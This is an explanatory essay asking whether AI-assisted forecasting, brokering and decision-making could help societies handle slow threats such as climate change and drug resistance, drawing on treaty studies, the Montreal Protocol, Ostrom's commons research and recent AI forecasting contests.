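# Could AI-assisted coordination protect societies from slow, self-inflicted catastrophe better than human institutions alone?

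## What is being compared, and how can a society harm itself without meaning to?

Catastrophic self-harm is very large damage that a society brings on itself through its members' ordinary choices, with no attacker and no intention to destroy. People drive, heat their homes, clear land, raise animals and take medicines for everyday reasons, and together they warm the climate or make the drugs that modern medicine depends on less effective. Such damage usually comes from a slow, diffuse threat, meaning a danger that builds over years or decades, has many contributors and spreads its harm over many people.

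Societies defend themselves against slow, self-inflicted catastrophe with governments, courts, treaties, regulators and community rules. AI-assisted coordination is a newer idea that uses artificial intelligence to help a group notice a shared problem, agree on a response or keep to it. Whether this help would make societies safer depends first on why such catastrophes are so hard to stop.

Climate change is the best-known case. Humanity emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to about 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, and under current policies the world could be 2.8°C warmer by 2100 than before industrialisation. These figures come from the UN Environment Programme's Emissions Gap Report 2026, as reported in Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026).

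Antimicrobial resistance gets less attention. Microbes evolve to survive the drugs meant to kill them, and every course of antibiotics, needed or not, favours the resistant ones. About one in six bacterial infections worldwide now resists standard antibiotics, and between 2018 and 2023 resistance rose in more than 40 per cent of the combinations of bacterium and drug that the World Health Organization (WHO) tracks (Mishra, *Antibiotic resistance surges globally, UN health agency warns*, 2025). Bacterial resistance contributed to more than 4.7 million deaths in 2021 (Obinna, *AMR*, 2026). It spreads through ordinary choices, as when a doctor without a test result prescribes an antibiotic to be safe, a farmer adds one to the feed because the animals put on weight faster, or a patient buys pills over the counter. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance*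 (Hoffman, Caleo and colleagues, 2015) cites a review in which use without a prescription ranged from 19 to 100 per cent in countries outside northern Europe and North America.

What counts as catastrophic depends partly on definition. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines the devastation of civilisation as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. Drug resistance falls far short of that. The WHO estimates some 39 million deaths between now and 2050, according to The Straits Times' *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns* (2026), which is about half of one per cent of the present world population. Bostrom evidently thought that actual climate change falls short too, since the paper's example is an imaginary Earth that warms by 15 or 20°C. Catastrophic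 self-harm is a looser and lower standard, which tens of millions of early deaths meet.

Bostrom's typology also contrasts slow harms with sudden dangers. In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do so, for example through a nuclear first strike. In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each have a reason to do something slightly harmful, and the harm adds up even if no such powerful actor exists. These reasons must appeal to nearly everyone. Global warming, for example, would not be a problem if only a small fraction of the people able to drive a car or cut down a tree did so.

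*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive catastrophes from accumulative ones and quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's comparison of nuclear weapons with climate change. Nuclear weapons pose a small risk of sudden ruin, whereas with climate change some level of catastrophe is certain and the main uncertainty is how bad it will get. So a government trying to prevent nuclear war is trying to stop an event, but one trying to limit warming has to slow a gradual process and can never identify the day it succeeded.

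Crisis management researchers use a related term, "creeping crisis". *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) defines it as a threat that evolves over time and across places, follows precursor events, attracts uneven attention and gets too little response from the authorities. The paper's textbook example of the opposite is the Cuban Missile Crisis, which had a clear beginning and end. Other cases are harder to classify. Boin and colleagues count Covid-19 as creeping, whereas a WHO official quoted in The Straits Times called it the visible disease, in contrast to drug-resistant infections, which have killed for years without anyone raising the alarm as they should. SSCI's *Creeping crises* (2025) allows that one could already call antimicrobial resistance acute, since it kills 1.3 million people a year. That seems right about the deaths, but it doesn't change the feature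 that matters for coordination, which is that the total grows out of many small contributions and no contributor faces a deadline.

### A game with ten countries

People may keep adding to such damage even when they can see it coming, often because they face a collective action problem. In such a problem, each party gains by not contributing to a shared effort, although all would be better off if everyone contributed.

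Suppose ten countries can each spend 1 unit on prevention, and each unit spent gives every country, including the spender, a benefit of 0.3. One country's unit then produces 3 units of benefit in total, but the spender receives only 0.3. If *k* other countries spend, a country ends up with 0.3(*k* + 1) − 1 if it also spends and 0.3*k* if it does not.

| Other countries that pay | Result for a country that pays | Result for a country that does not |
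|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 9 | 2.0 | 2.7 |

Not paying leaves a country 0.7 better off in every row, so each country prefers to leave the cost to the others. If all ten do this, each gets 0 instead of the 2 it would get if they all paid.

In the middle row, the four countries that pay each come out ahead by 0.2 even if the other six do nothing, so a partial agreement can be worth having. Yet each of the four would do better by leaving, because it would still gain 0.9 from the other three's payments, while those three would lose money. A fine of more than 0.7 on any country that does not pay would remove this incentive to leave. So would a binding treaty that takes effect only if all ten join, since each country would then get 2 by joining and 0 by refusing. Both remedies require someone to check who has paid and act against those who have not.

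Hoffman and colleagues find this structure in antimicrobial resistance, where every national government would gain from cooperation but none wants to bear its share of the cost. They blame the lack of action on failures of global governance and markets rather than a lack of awareness. Better information would not change the entries in the table above. Dasdan's review of the literature in *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes's point that such dilemmas persist even when everyone involved fully understands the collective harm.

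The game makes cooperation harder than it is in real life in some ways. Its countries are identical and choose only once. A real country might be large enough to gain more than 1 unit of benefit from its own spending, and would then pay regardless of what the others did. The cost of prevention can also fall. If it were 0.25 instead of 1, every country would pay for its own sake and the dilemma would vanish, which is one reason cheaper solar panels matter. Countries also deal with each other repeatedly, which can sustain cooperation, though Dasdan notes that the standard proofs assume patient players, endless repetition and actions that everybody can observe. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found communities that managed shared resources well under conditions such as small groups, clear boundaries and the capacity to monitor, few of which hold for the atmosphere.

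In other respects the game makes prevention look too easy, because all its payoffs arrive at once. With slow threats, the people who bear the burden are mostly not the people who benefit. If each country's gain of 0.3 arrives forty years from now, a government that discounts the future at 3 per cent a year values it today at about 0.09. It values the gain to all ten countries together at about 0.92, which is less than the 1 unit that prevention costs. At that rate, even a perfect agreement among present governments would leave the prevention undone. At 2 per cent, the joint gain would be worth about 1.36, and the agreement would still make sense. People who are not yet born cannot bargain, so solving the problem between countries may not solve the problem between generations.

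Societies also cannot simply reverse the damage. Bringing warming back to 1.5°C would require removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air over this century, Mail & Guardian reports, or roughly eight years of emissions at the 2024 rate. According to the UN assessment, it is uncertain whether anyone can do this on that scale. Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares* also warns that a return to 1.5°C would not mean a return to the same world.

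The other difficulty is that no single moment forces a decision. Five years of carbon dioxide emissions at current levels raise peak warming by around 0.1°C, so a one-year delay adds about 0.02°C, which no voter could feel. A government that puts off action until next year is never obviously wrong, and it can make the same argument the year after, but twenty such delays add 0.4°C. Boin and colleagues observe that a creeping crisis gives the authorities time to act, which helps only if they realise that time matters. They add that success against a symptom can draw attention away from the cause. For example, a hospital that contains one resistant outbreak may also remove the reason anyone was worried about resistance.

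### Detection, agreement and compliance

Any collective response requires three steps: detection (noticing the threat), agreement (settling what to do) and compliance (doing it). In the ten-country game, detection means learning that 1 unit of spending yields 3. The countries then face the temptation of 0.7 twice, first when they decide whether to sign an agreement and again when they have to pay.

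Antimicrobial resistance shows how unevenly the steps can go, since many governments have agreed on a plan for a problem they cannot properly measure. KBC's *WHO warns of gaps in global flight against antimicrobial resistance* (2026) describes a WHO survey of 183 countries, in which 173 had drawn up a national plan but only 22 per cent said they had both funded and fully implemented it. Only 36 per cent had a national reference laboratory equipped to test for the selected bacteria and fungi. Zawya's *World Health Organization (WHO) warns of widespread resistance to common antibiotics worldwide* (2025) carries a WHO statement that 48 per cent of countries sent no data to the global surveillance system in 2023, and that about half of those that did still lacked the means to produce reliable figures.

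A failure at any one step can defeat the whole response, so the value of help depends on which step it improves. In an invented example, a society has a 90 per cent chance of detecting a threat in time, detection leads to agreement half the time, and agreements hold one time in five. The whole response then succeeds 9 per cent of the time. Perfect detection would raise that to 10 per cent, while doubling the share of agreements that hold would raise it to 18 per cent.

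The steps also affect one another. Poor detection undermines compliance, because verification (checking that parties do what they promised) requires measurements. Firmer compliance can lead parties to agree to less. According to Hoffman and colleagues, stronger international commitments tend to have less content: states readily adopt treaties but leave out ambitious goals, which they save for non-binding declarations.

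### The two options

Unaided institutions are governments, courts, treaties, regulators and community rules that work without substantial help from AI. A health ministry whose staff draft letters with a chatbot still counts as unaided.

A fair comparison should allow for these institutions improving. The number of countries with a plan against antimicrobial resistance rose from 79 in 2017 to 173 in 2026, and participation in the WHO's surveillance system rose from 25 countries in 2016 to 104 in 2023. In 2024 world leaders committed to cutting deaths associated with bacterial resistance by 10 per cent by 2030. Obinna reports that the WHO expected to launch a new global action plan for 2026–2036, and an independent panel on evidence, at a ministerial conference in Abuja on 6–8 December 2026. On climate, the UN reviewed more than 220 policies and found that many had cut emissions, according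 to Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026), and solar capacity has grown seven times faster than forecasters expected when governments adopted the Paris Agreement. Institutions can also go backwards, as the United States did when it left that agreement. *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yang and Sandberg, 2023) argues that the outcome of many catastrophic risks depends on how well human groups perform, and observes that societies often build the relevant institutions only after a disaster.

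The alternative keeps the institutions and adds AI to them. Delegation, which means handing a decision to an AI system, comes in three degrees. In advising, the system supplies forecasts, warnings or recommendations, which people may ignore. In brokering, it gathers the parties' positions, proposes terms and revises them, but no term binds anyone until the parties accept it. In deciding, the system's output takes effect without further human approval. For the ten countries, an adviser would estimate the 0.3, a broker would look for a division of costs that all ten could sign, and a decider would set each country's contribution.

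Whether a system advises or decides depends in practice on what happens if people do nothing. A recommendation has no effect unless somebody acts on it, whereas a deciding system's quota stands until somebody overrides it. If officials never dare to depart from an adviser's figures, the adviser is close to deciding, whatever its formal role.

Because the question is comparative, a flaw matters only to the extent that it is worse in one option than in the other. An AI system with poor data may miss an outbreak, but so may a ministry without a laboratory, so the two should be compared on how often they do. Both are also open to capture, in which an institution or system comes to serve the interests it exists to restrain. Companies might bend an AI system to their purposes, as they can regulators. Benefits should be compared in the same way. An agreement that diplomats would have reached anyway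 does not count in favor of an AI broker, and an AI system of 2036 should be compared with the institutions of 2036, after ten more years of reform.

Some flaws of one option have little or no counterpart in the other, and those count almost in full. If a hundred governments relied on one model, a single error could mislead all of them in the same week, whereas a hundred separate ministries would be unlikely to all make the same error at once. Kasirzadeh also raises the possibility that many modest harms from AI could accumulate and weaken political and economic systems until some shock brings them down. Heavy reliance on AI might then become a slow, diffuse threat itself, and a fair comparison has to count that risk against AI-assisted coordination.

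## How well have existing institutions dealt with slow, diffuse threats?

Countries have concluded more than 250,000 international treaties, but researchers have tested the effects of very few. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviews the available evidence. Its search of 24,096 records found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effect. Only 82 gave enough detail to combine, and these provided 199 estimates for 53 treaties.

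The treaties covered the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues, security, and trade and finance. Only the trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their aims. Treaties in the other five areas had no detectable overall effect.

Within those five areas, the researchers also compared treaties with and without four design features: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency rules and enforcement. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a brief for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that only enforcement, meaning measures such as fining a country or expelling it from the treaty's bodies, was associated with better results. This matters for AI-assisted coordination because the other three features mainly reveal who is doing what, which is also the information AI can supply most easily.

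In their earlier paper on drug resistance, Hoffman and colleagues point to reciprocity to explain why trade is the exception. A government that breaks a trade agreement hurts particular exporters abroad, and their government can bring a claim and retaliate if it wins. Human rights treaties create no such interest, since a country loses little when another one mistreats its own citizens. Poirier told Nautilus, in *Do International Treaties Work*, that trade and finance treaties did well with or without a formal enforcement mechanism, which fits this explanation. Unfortunately, trade is also the area that least resembles a slow, diffuse threat, since no exporter loses an order when a neighbouring country burns more coal.

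The review does not prove that most treaties are useless. To combine outcomes as different as child labour and pollution, the team divided each estimate by its standard error to get a Z-statistic. Suppose one treaty cuts a pollutant by 20 per cent, but sparse data give a standard error of 12 points. Its Z is about 1.7, below the usual threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance. Another treaty raises trade by 2 per cent with a standard error of 0.5, giving a Z of 4. The second treaty scores higher, though the first may well matter more. Customs offices count trade carefully, so better data could explain part of the gap between trade and environmental treaties. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many apparently ineffective treaties may simply lack rigorous studies.

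The finding on enforcement has a different weakness. Governments more readily accept penalties for things they already intend to do, so an enforcement clause might be a sign of commitment rather than a cause of it. However, the published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, confirms that the team planned the comparison in advance. The finding also agrees with the ten-country game, in which a large enough penalty removes the reason to leave.

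### Testing a treaty that nearly everyone has joined

The treaties that matter most here can rarely be tested in the natural way, by comparing members with non-members, because nearly every country has joined. The WHO's tobacco convention, for example, binds 181 countries, including all but 13 of the UN's members.

The few countries that stay out also differ from the rest in ways that affect smoking. Countries choose which treaties to join, so those that join may be the ones that would have behaved well anyway, a problem known as selection bias. The political scientist Jana von Stein raised it against earlier evidence that treaties change behaviour. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) replies that a treaty can both attract well-behaved states and hold them to their promises when those promises become inconvenient. Evidence of selection bias therefore does not rule out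 an effect on behaviour.

When few countries stay outside a treaty, researchers can compare early adopters with late ones, as *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child* does. Some of the late adopters joined as early as 1993, so the comparison is only informative from 1991 to about 1995. The study found no significant link between adoption and child mortality, but mortality might take longer than that to change. Four or five years is also very short for studying a threat that builds over decades.

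The other way is to compare countries with their own past. Suppose smoking fell by 20 cigarettes per adult each year before a treaty and by 30 a year afterwards. In an interrupted time series analysis, the treaty's estimated effect is the extra 10 a year, assuming the old trend would otherwise have continued.

*Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues, 2019) compared smoking trends before and after the convention was adopted in 2003, using data from 71 countries where over 95 per cent of the world's cigarettes are smoked. Smoking was already falling before 2003, and the study found no sign that it fell faster afterwards. The researchers also built a model that predicted smoking after 2003 from each country's economy, politics and other characteristics. By 2008 people were smoking 150 more cigarettes per adult than the model predicted, but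 a gap had to reach 364 to fall outside its 95 per cent range, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit of 200 cigarettes per adult.

Five years later, Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues (2024), in *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention*, reached the opposite conclusion about the same treaty. They looked at smokers under 25, measured from when each country ratified, and used only the ten years before ratification as the baseline. Across 170 countries, they found 24 million fewer young smokers after a decade than the earlier trend implied. The uncertainty range, 0.4 million to 47.6 million, only just excludes zero. The estimate also leaves out China, where youth smoking rose.

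The two studies' findings also differ on where the treaty helped. The 2019 study found faster declines in rich countries and extra smoking in poorer ones, while Paraje and colleagues found the largest falls in the poorest countries and slowing progress in rich ones. They measured different things, so both could be right. But the conflict shows how much the results depend on the choice of baseline, and anyone who claims that an AI system improved a global treaty will face the same difficulty.

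Both teams do agree that the policies the convention recommends work when governments carry them out, so the main weakness is compliance. In countries that raised cigarette taxes by at least 10 percentage points, the decline in youth smoking sped up by 2.1 per cent a year, compared with 0.7 per cent elsewhere.

### Why the ozone treaty worked

The Montreal Protocol is the best counterexample to this poor record. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and aerosol sprays, destroyed ozone in the upper atmosphere that shields life from ultraviolet light. The danger was slow and diffuse because millions of people used the products and the extra skin cancers would appear over decades.

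Twenty-four countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and every UN member later ratified it. Developed countries phased out CFCs by 1995 and the rest of the world by 2010, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*. *Lessons for COP30* reports a 98 per cent reduction in ozone-depleting substances. In 2022 a UN-backed scientific panel expected the ozone layer to recover to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

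The ten-country game helps explain how this happened. In that game, each country gained 0.7 by leaving the work to others, but four features of the ozone problem and the treaty changed the numbers.

A small group of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont, an American company, made about a quarter. Governments could therefore cut production at the factory instead of policing everyone who owned a refrigerator.

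Substitutes for CFCs were also feasible. If they halve the cost of prevention to 0.5, the temptation to stay out drops from 0.7 to 0.2. Some companies expected to sell the substitutes, so a ban on CFCs gave them a market. The US Environmental Protection Agency also estimated that cutting CFCs would benefit Americans far more than it cost them, even if the country acted alone.

Trade measures removed much of the remaining temptation to stay out of the treaty. Members stopped trading CFCs with countries outside it, and later stopped importing products that contained them. A country that stayed out lost suppliers and customers, and lost more with each new member. In the modified game, any loss above 0.2 makes joining worthwhile. A threat is much easier to ignore if carrying it out would hurt whoever made it. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), stresses that this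 threat was believable because members protected their own industries by carrying it out.

Poorer countries also needed financial help. Suppose a country must spend 0.5 to comply and gains only 0.1 from that spending. The threat of losing trade worth 0.2 would not persuade it to join, but a fund that covered the full 0.5 would. In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol created such a fund to pay the extra costs of developing countries, which already had ten additional years to comply. China and India joined soon afterwards.

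The parties could also start with a modest target. The original protocol required only a 50 per cent cut in CFCs, and governments moved to a full phase-out as the scientific evidence grew stronger and the substitutes improved.

Some researchers give the treaty less credit. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that countries would have made the cuts of the late 1980s out of self-interest. That may be true of the early cuts, but it is harder to believe of the later ones in developing countries, which depended on the fund. Another objection is that ozone was an easy problem. Researchers on environmental agreements call a problem benign when the parties want much the same thing, and some of the work surveyed in *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements* treats ozone as benign for the European Community.

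That objection has some force, but the parties' interests did not align on their own. China and India wanted cheap refrigeration, and the fund reconciled that with what the other parties wanted.

Compliance with the Montreal Protocol was not perfect either. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery. Scientists had the measurements to catch the violation, and a government was willing to act on them.

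### Kyoto, Paris and Antalya

The climate treaties have lacked most of these advantages. Greenhouse gases come from nearly every power station, farm and vehicle, and in 1997, when countries adopted the Kyoto Protocol, the alternatives to fossil fuels were expensive. Kyoto set binding targets for industrialised countries that averaged about 5 per cent below 1990 emissions for 2008 to 2012. Developing countries had no targets, and the United States signed the treaty but never ratified it.

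Under the Kyoto Protocol's rules, a country that missed its emissions target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30 per cent as a penalty. But each country also had to agree to its next target, so it could ask for a looser one or leave the treaty. Canada, which was far above its target, announced its withdrawal in 2011 and faced no penalty.

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country writes its own pledge, reports on its progress and submits a new pledge every five years. A country that does not meet its pledge faces no penalty.

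| | Montreal | Kyoto | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to cut | All members, poorer ones later | Industrialised countries | Each country as it chooses |
| Cost of staying out | Loss of trade | None | None |
| Cost of falling short | Possible loss of funding and trade rights | A larger cut later, avoidable by leaving | None |
| Help for poorer countries | Fund that covers the extra costs | Payments for individual projects | Finance pledges, often late or vague |

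Tyshenko, Larkin and Krewski describe the change from Kyoto to Paris as a move from a top-down to a bottom-up approach. They conclude that the gap between the cuts scientists call for and the results of negotiation was still growing after 30 years. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) is more positive, and credits the Paris Agreement with a key role in lowering projected warming and encouraging renewable energy, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025). Some of that progress would surely have come anyway as solar panels got cheaper. As with tobacco, nobody can say how much, because nearly every country is in the agreement and too few are left for comparison.

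Recent progress has been uneven. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) projected warming of 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries kept their pledges, down from 2.6 to 2.8°C a year earlier, but the 2026 edition raised the projection to 2.6°C. A co-author of the report blamed the formal withdrawal of the United States and upward revisions of past emissions, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026). American emissions also rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, by far the largest increase of any country. Global emissions were roughly flat that year, which Hindustan Times' *Emissions didn't spike in 2025* (2026) attributes partly to wildfires releasing less carbon, while fossil fuel emissions rose slightly.

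The 2026 figures also suggest that countries have mainly failed to agree to large enough emissions cuts. To keep the overshoot of 1.5°C as small as possible, emissions would have to fall 45 per cent by 2035. Mail & Guardian reports that the latest pledges, fully implemented, would cut them by only 11 to 15 per cent, a third of the required cut at best. Detection is not the main problem, since UNEP has measured the emissions gap every year since 2010.

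Compliance looks worse if one also counts countries' long-term promises to reach net-zero emissions. Keeping all of those promises would limit warming to 2.1°C, compared with 2.8°C under current policies. About 0.7°C of the projected warming is therefore due to governments not yet having adopted policies to meet their promises. The remaining 0.6°C above the 1.5°C goal is due to the promises being too weak to meet it.

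The COP31 climate summit in Antalya, Türkiye, in November 2026 ended without a climate deal. The hosts proposed an overall political statement, the Antalya Pact, which acknowledged that warming would exceed 1.5°C but did not mention fossil fuels. Three years earlier, in Dubai, countries had agreed to transition away from them. The European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others objected to the pact. Because the talks require consensus, it failed after almost 50 hours of overtime (Mail & Guardian, *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen*, 2026).

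Accounts differ on who was to blame for the deadlock over COP31's final pact. Sources in the Turkish presidency told reporters that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels and that the EU then objected to trade provisions, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. The EU said it could not support a text that ignored the role of fossil fuels. The Centre for Science and Environment, an Indian think tank, reported in Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026) that Saudi Arabia and Russia also opposed a separate decision on cutting emissions.

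The Paris Agreement remains in force, and countries settled 36 agenda items, including guidance on carbon markets and new arrangements for a fund that helps poorer countries adapt. But the fund received pledges of about $50 million, against a target of at least $1.2 billion for 2026 to 2029. Countries had also promised in 2025 to triple adaptation finance by 2035, but in Antalya they could not agree on the baseline amount to be tripled. Until they do, nobody can verify whether they have kept the promise.

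### Villages, fisheries and the atmosphere

Besides treaties, the record includes communities that manage their own shared resources. Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) described irrigation systems, forests and pastures that their users had run successfully for 100 to 1,000 years. These are common-pool resources, meaning shared stocks that each user can draw down and that collapse if overused. Many scholars had assumed that only private ownership or state control could save such resources.

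Two communities that shared a resource made cheating easy to see and gave somebody a personal reason to look for it. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade villagers to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. Neighbours could check this by counting cows, and the official who fined offenders kept half the money. In Alanya, on the Turkish coast, fishers had fought over the best spots until they agreed on a rota. They drew lots for starting places each September, and every day each boat moved one place along, so everyone got a turn at the good spots. Anyone who took the wrong spot would meet the fisher whose turn it was.

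Ostrom drew eight design principles from the cases that lasted, listed here beside the situation of the atmosphere.

| Ostrom's principle | The atmosphere |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | Everyone uses it, and nobody can shut anyone out |
| Rules that suit local conditions | One negotiation covers nearly 200 very different countries |
| Users can help to change the rules | Governments can, but future generations cannot |
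| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Countries report largely on themselves |
| Penalties that start small and grow | Paris has none |
| Cheap, quick ways to settle disputes | Slow talks that require consensus |
| Outside authorities respect the users' right to organise | No authority stands above the states |
| Smaller groups nested within larger ones | Partly met, through cities, regions and the EU |

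Later evidence has mostly supported the principles. Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies in 2010 and found that well-managed resources tended to satisfy them, although according to some of the studies the list was incomplete. None of this evidence is experimental, so the rules may explain only part of the success. A close-knit village, for example, may find it easier both to write good rules and to look after its pasture.

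It is much less clear whether the principles can work for the whole planet. In *Revisiting the Commons* (1999), Ostrom and four colleagues listed the obstacles: far more users, greater cultural differences, resources that affect one another, faster change, and the need for every state to consent. They added that humanity has only one globe to experiment with. Villages can learn from a neighbor that ruins its pasture, but there is no second atmosphere for testing a different rule.

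Ostrom later argued that people should not wait for a single global solution. Cities, companies and regions can cut emissions for local benefits, such as cleaner air or lower fuel bills, and can learn from one another. In the ten-country game, these benefits offset part of the 1 unit that prevention costs. This approach works well for cuts that nearly pay for themselves but does little for expensive ones. It can also move the damage elsewhere, as when protecting a forest sends loggers across the border. *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy* notes research in which broad international cooperation generally reduced such displacement. Local action therefore makes a global agreement easier to reach but does not replace it.

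### Drug resistance and pandemics

Another weakness of health agreements is that countries mostly assess their own compliance. Under the International Health Regulations, governments had until June 2012 to build basic capacities for detecting and handling outbreaks. In their paper on drug resistance, Hoffman and colleagues note that 81 countries asked for a second two-year extension in 2014, and another 48 did not report their position. They list such unmet commitments as one of four weaknesses in the response to resistance, along with poor coordination, weak leadership and a lack of money. Coordination is poor because health ministers meet at the WHO and agriculture ministers meet at the UN's food agency, although both human medicine and farming drive resistance.

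The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO members adopted in May 2025, follows the same pattern. Deol, Hannon and colleagues (2025) report in *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* that negotiators removed the word "compliance" from the 35-article text, which requires only periodic reports. They add that researchers routinely question the self-assessments countries already submit under the health regulations, and that independent evaluations are voluntary. The new agreement leaves stronger monitoring to a governing body that starts work only after 60 countries have ratified. Judging by the 2022 treaty review, an agreement with reporting but no enforcement is unlikely to achieve much, though it may help by giving health ministries a reason to ask for money.

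### When unaided institutions have succeeded

The successes share several conditions. The people causing the damage were identifiable, either because they were few, like the CFC producers, or because they could watch each other, like the fishers of Alanya. They could afford to comply, or others helped them pay. Those who broke the rules or stayed out of the agreement lost something they valued, and those who imposed the penalty suffered little from it. The parties could also adjust the rules as they learned more.

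This list overlaps with one that Hoffman and the health researcher John-Arne Røttingen proposed for health treaties. They name incentives that match the parties' own interests, institutions that promote compliance, and organised groups that push governments to act. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* uses their list to explain the failure of a code that asks rich countries not to recruit health workers in ways that harm poorer ones. Four years after the code's adoption, most of the officials and experts interviewed in four high-income countries reported that it had led to no significant change in policy.

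With so few clear successes, nobody can tell which of these conditions are essential. Montreal succeeded without a small group of users, and Alanya without a fund. The conditions can also change. DuPont shelved its research on CFC substitutes in the early 1980s and resumed it when regulation began to look likely, so a government can lower the cost of complying with regulation by making it credible. Falling solar prices have already made it practical to replace some fossil fuels, as those substitutes made it practical to replace CFCs. No such replacement is in sight for drug resistance, because bacteria will evolve to survive each new antibiotic too.

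## How could AI make large groups better at acting together?

Existing institutions have succeeded under conditions that most slow threats lack, and proponents of AI-assisted coordination hope software can supply some of those conditions. An early statement of the idea is *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) from Forethought, a research group that studies how humanity might cope with advanced AI. The paper proposes tools for forecasting, negotiating and checking that parties keep their promises.

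Forethought was mainly concerned with risks from AI itself, such as companies and countries racing to build dangerous systems. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) extends the reasoning to climate change and antibiotic resistance, which he also sees as coordination problems. He thinks AI could model the parties' incentives, find a way to a better outcome, and help them trust one another and hold one another to agreements.

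Whether AI could help large groups act together depends on what stops them from agreeing now. *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, cites the political scientist James Fearon on why leaders fight wars when some settlement would have left every side better off. Often they cannot share information honestly, or cannot make promises that others can rely on. The same obstacles hinder agreements on fishing, carbon emissions and antibiotic use. Large groups also run out of time. Two hundred countries form 19,900 pairs, and no delegation can talk properly with all the others during a two-week summit.

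### Forecasting

Forecasting is the most developed of the proposed tools. It mostly helps people detect dangers before they arrive, but Forethought hopes it could also help them agree. If two governments both trust a system with a long record of accurate forecasts, they have less to argue about.

An AI forecaster is usually an ordinary language model inside a program that guides it through a long research task. In July 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander tried one from the company FutureSearch for *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* on Astral Codex Ten. He asked it how likely Americans were to catch half as many colds by 2040. The system ran several copies of the model on different parts of the question, cited 212 sources and after five minutes estimated the chance at 7 per cent, at a cost of $8. A competing system estimated 8.8 per cent, and a human expert estimated 5 to 10 per cent. These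 estimates are impressively close, but all three could be wrong in the same way, and nobody will know until 2040.

The best AI systems now forecast roughly as well as the best people on questions that resolve within months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' services, disputes this, pointing out that the human forecasts in the comparison date from 2024, while the AI systems keep improving.

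The objection is fair, and the institute acknowledges it, but contests with fresh human forecasts have had similar results. In early 2026, Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compared a team of ten bots with a team of ten professionals on 99 questions. The bots scored −1.25, where zero is a tie, and chance could explain a gap that small. In the second quarter of 2025 they had scored −20.03. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot. Then on 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth (Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*).

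The fall in the price of forecasts may matter more than the scores. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A health ministry that could never have paid for a forecast of drug resistance in each of its districts could now commission one for every district each month.

None of this shows that AI can forecast slow threats. The Metaculus Cup covers four months, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* lists several skills that nobody has yet demonstrated. One is conditional forecasting, such as predicting for a health minister what will happen to resistance if the government bans antibiotics in animal feed. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones.

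Even an accurate conditional forecast could mislead the minister. Governments may be most likely to ban antibiotics in feed when resistance is already rising fast, so a good forecaster would correctly predict more resistance in countries with a ban. The minister needs a causal forecast, which compares the same country with and without the ban. No one can observe both outcomes in the real world, so the institute is studying the problem in Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and watch what happens.

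Forecasts over decades are harder still to check. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* reviewed past forecasts of ten years or more and found that many were too vague to score. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored expert judgments from 1988 and 1997 over periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes to borders. Those forecasters were all human, so the study provides little evidence about how well machines would do.

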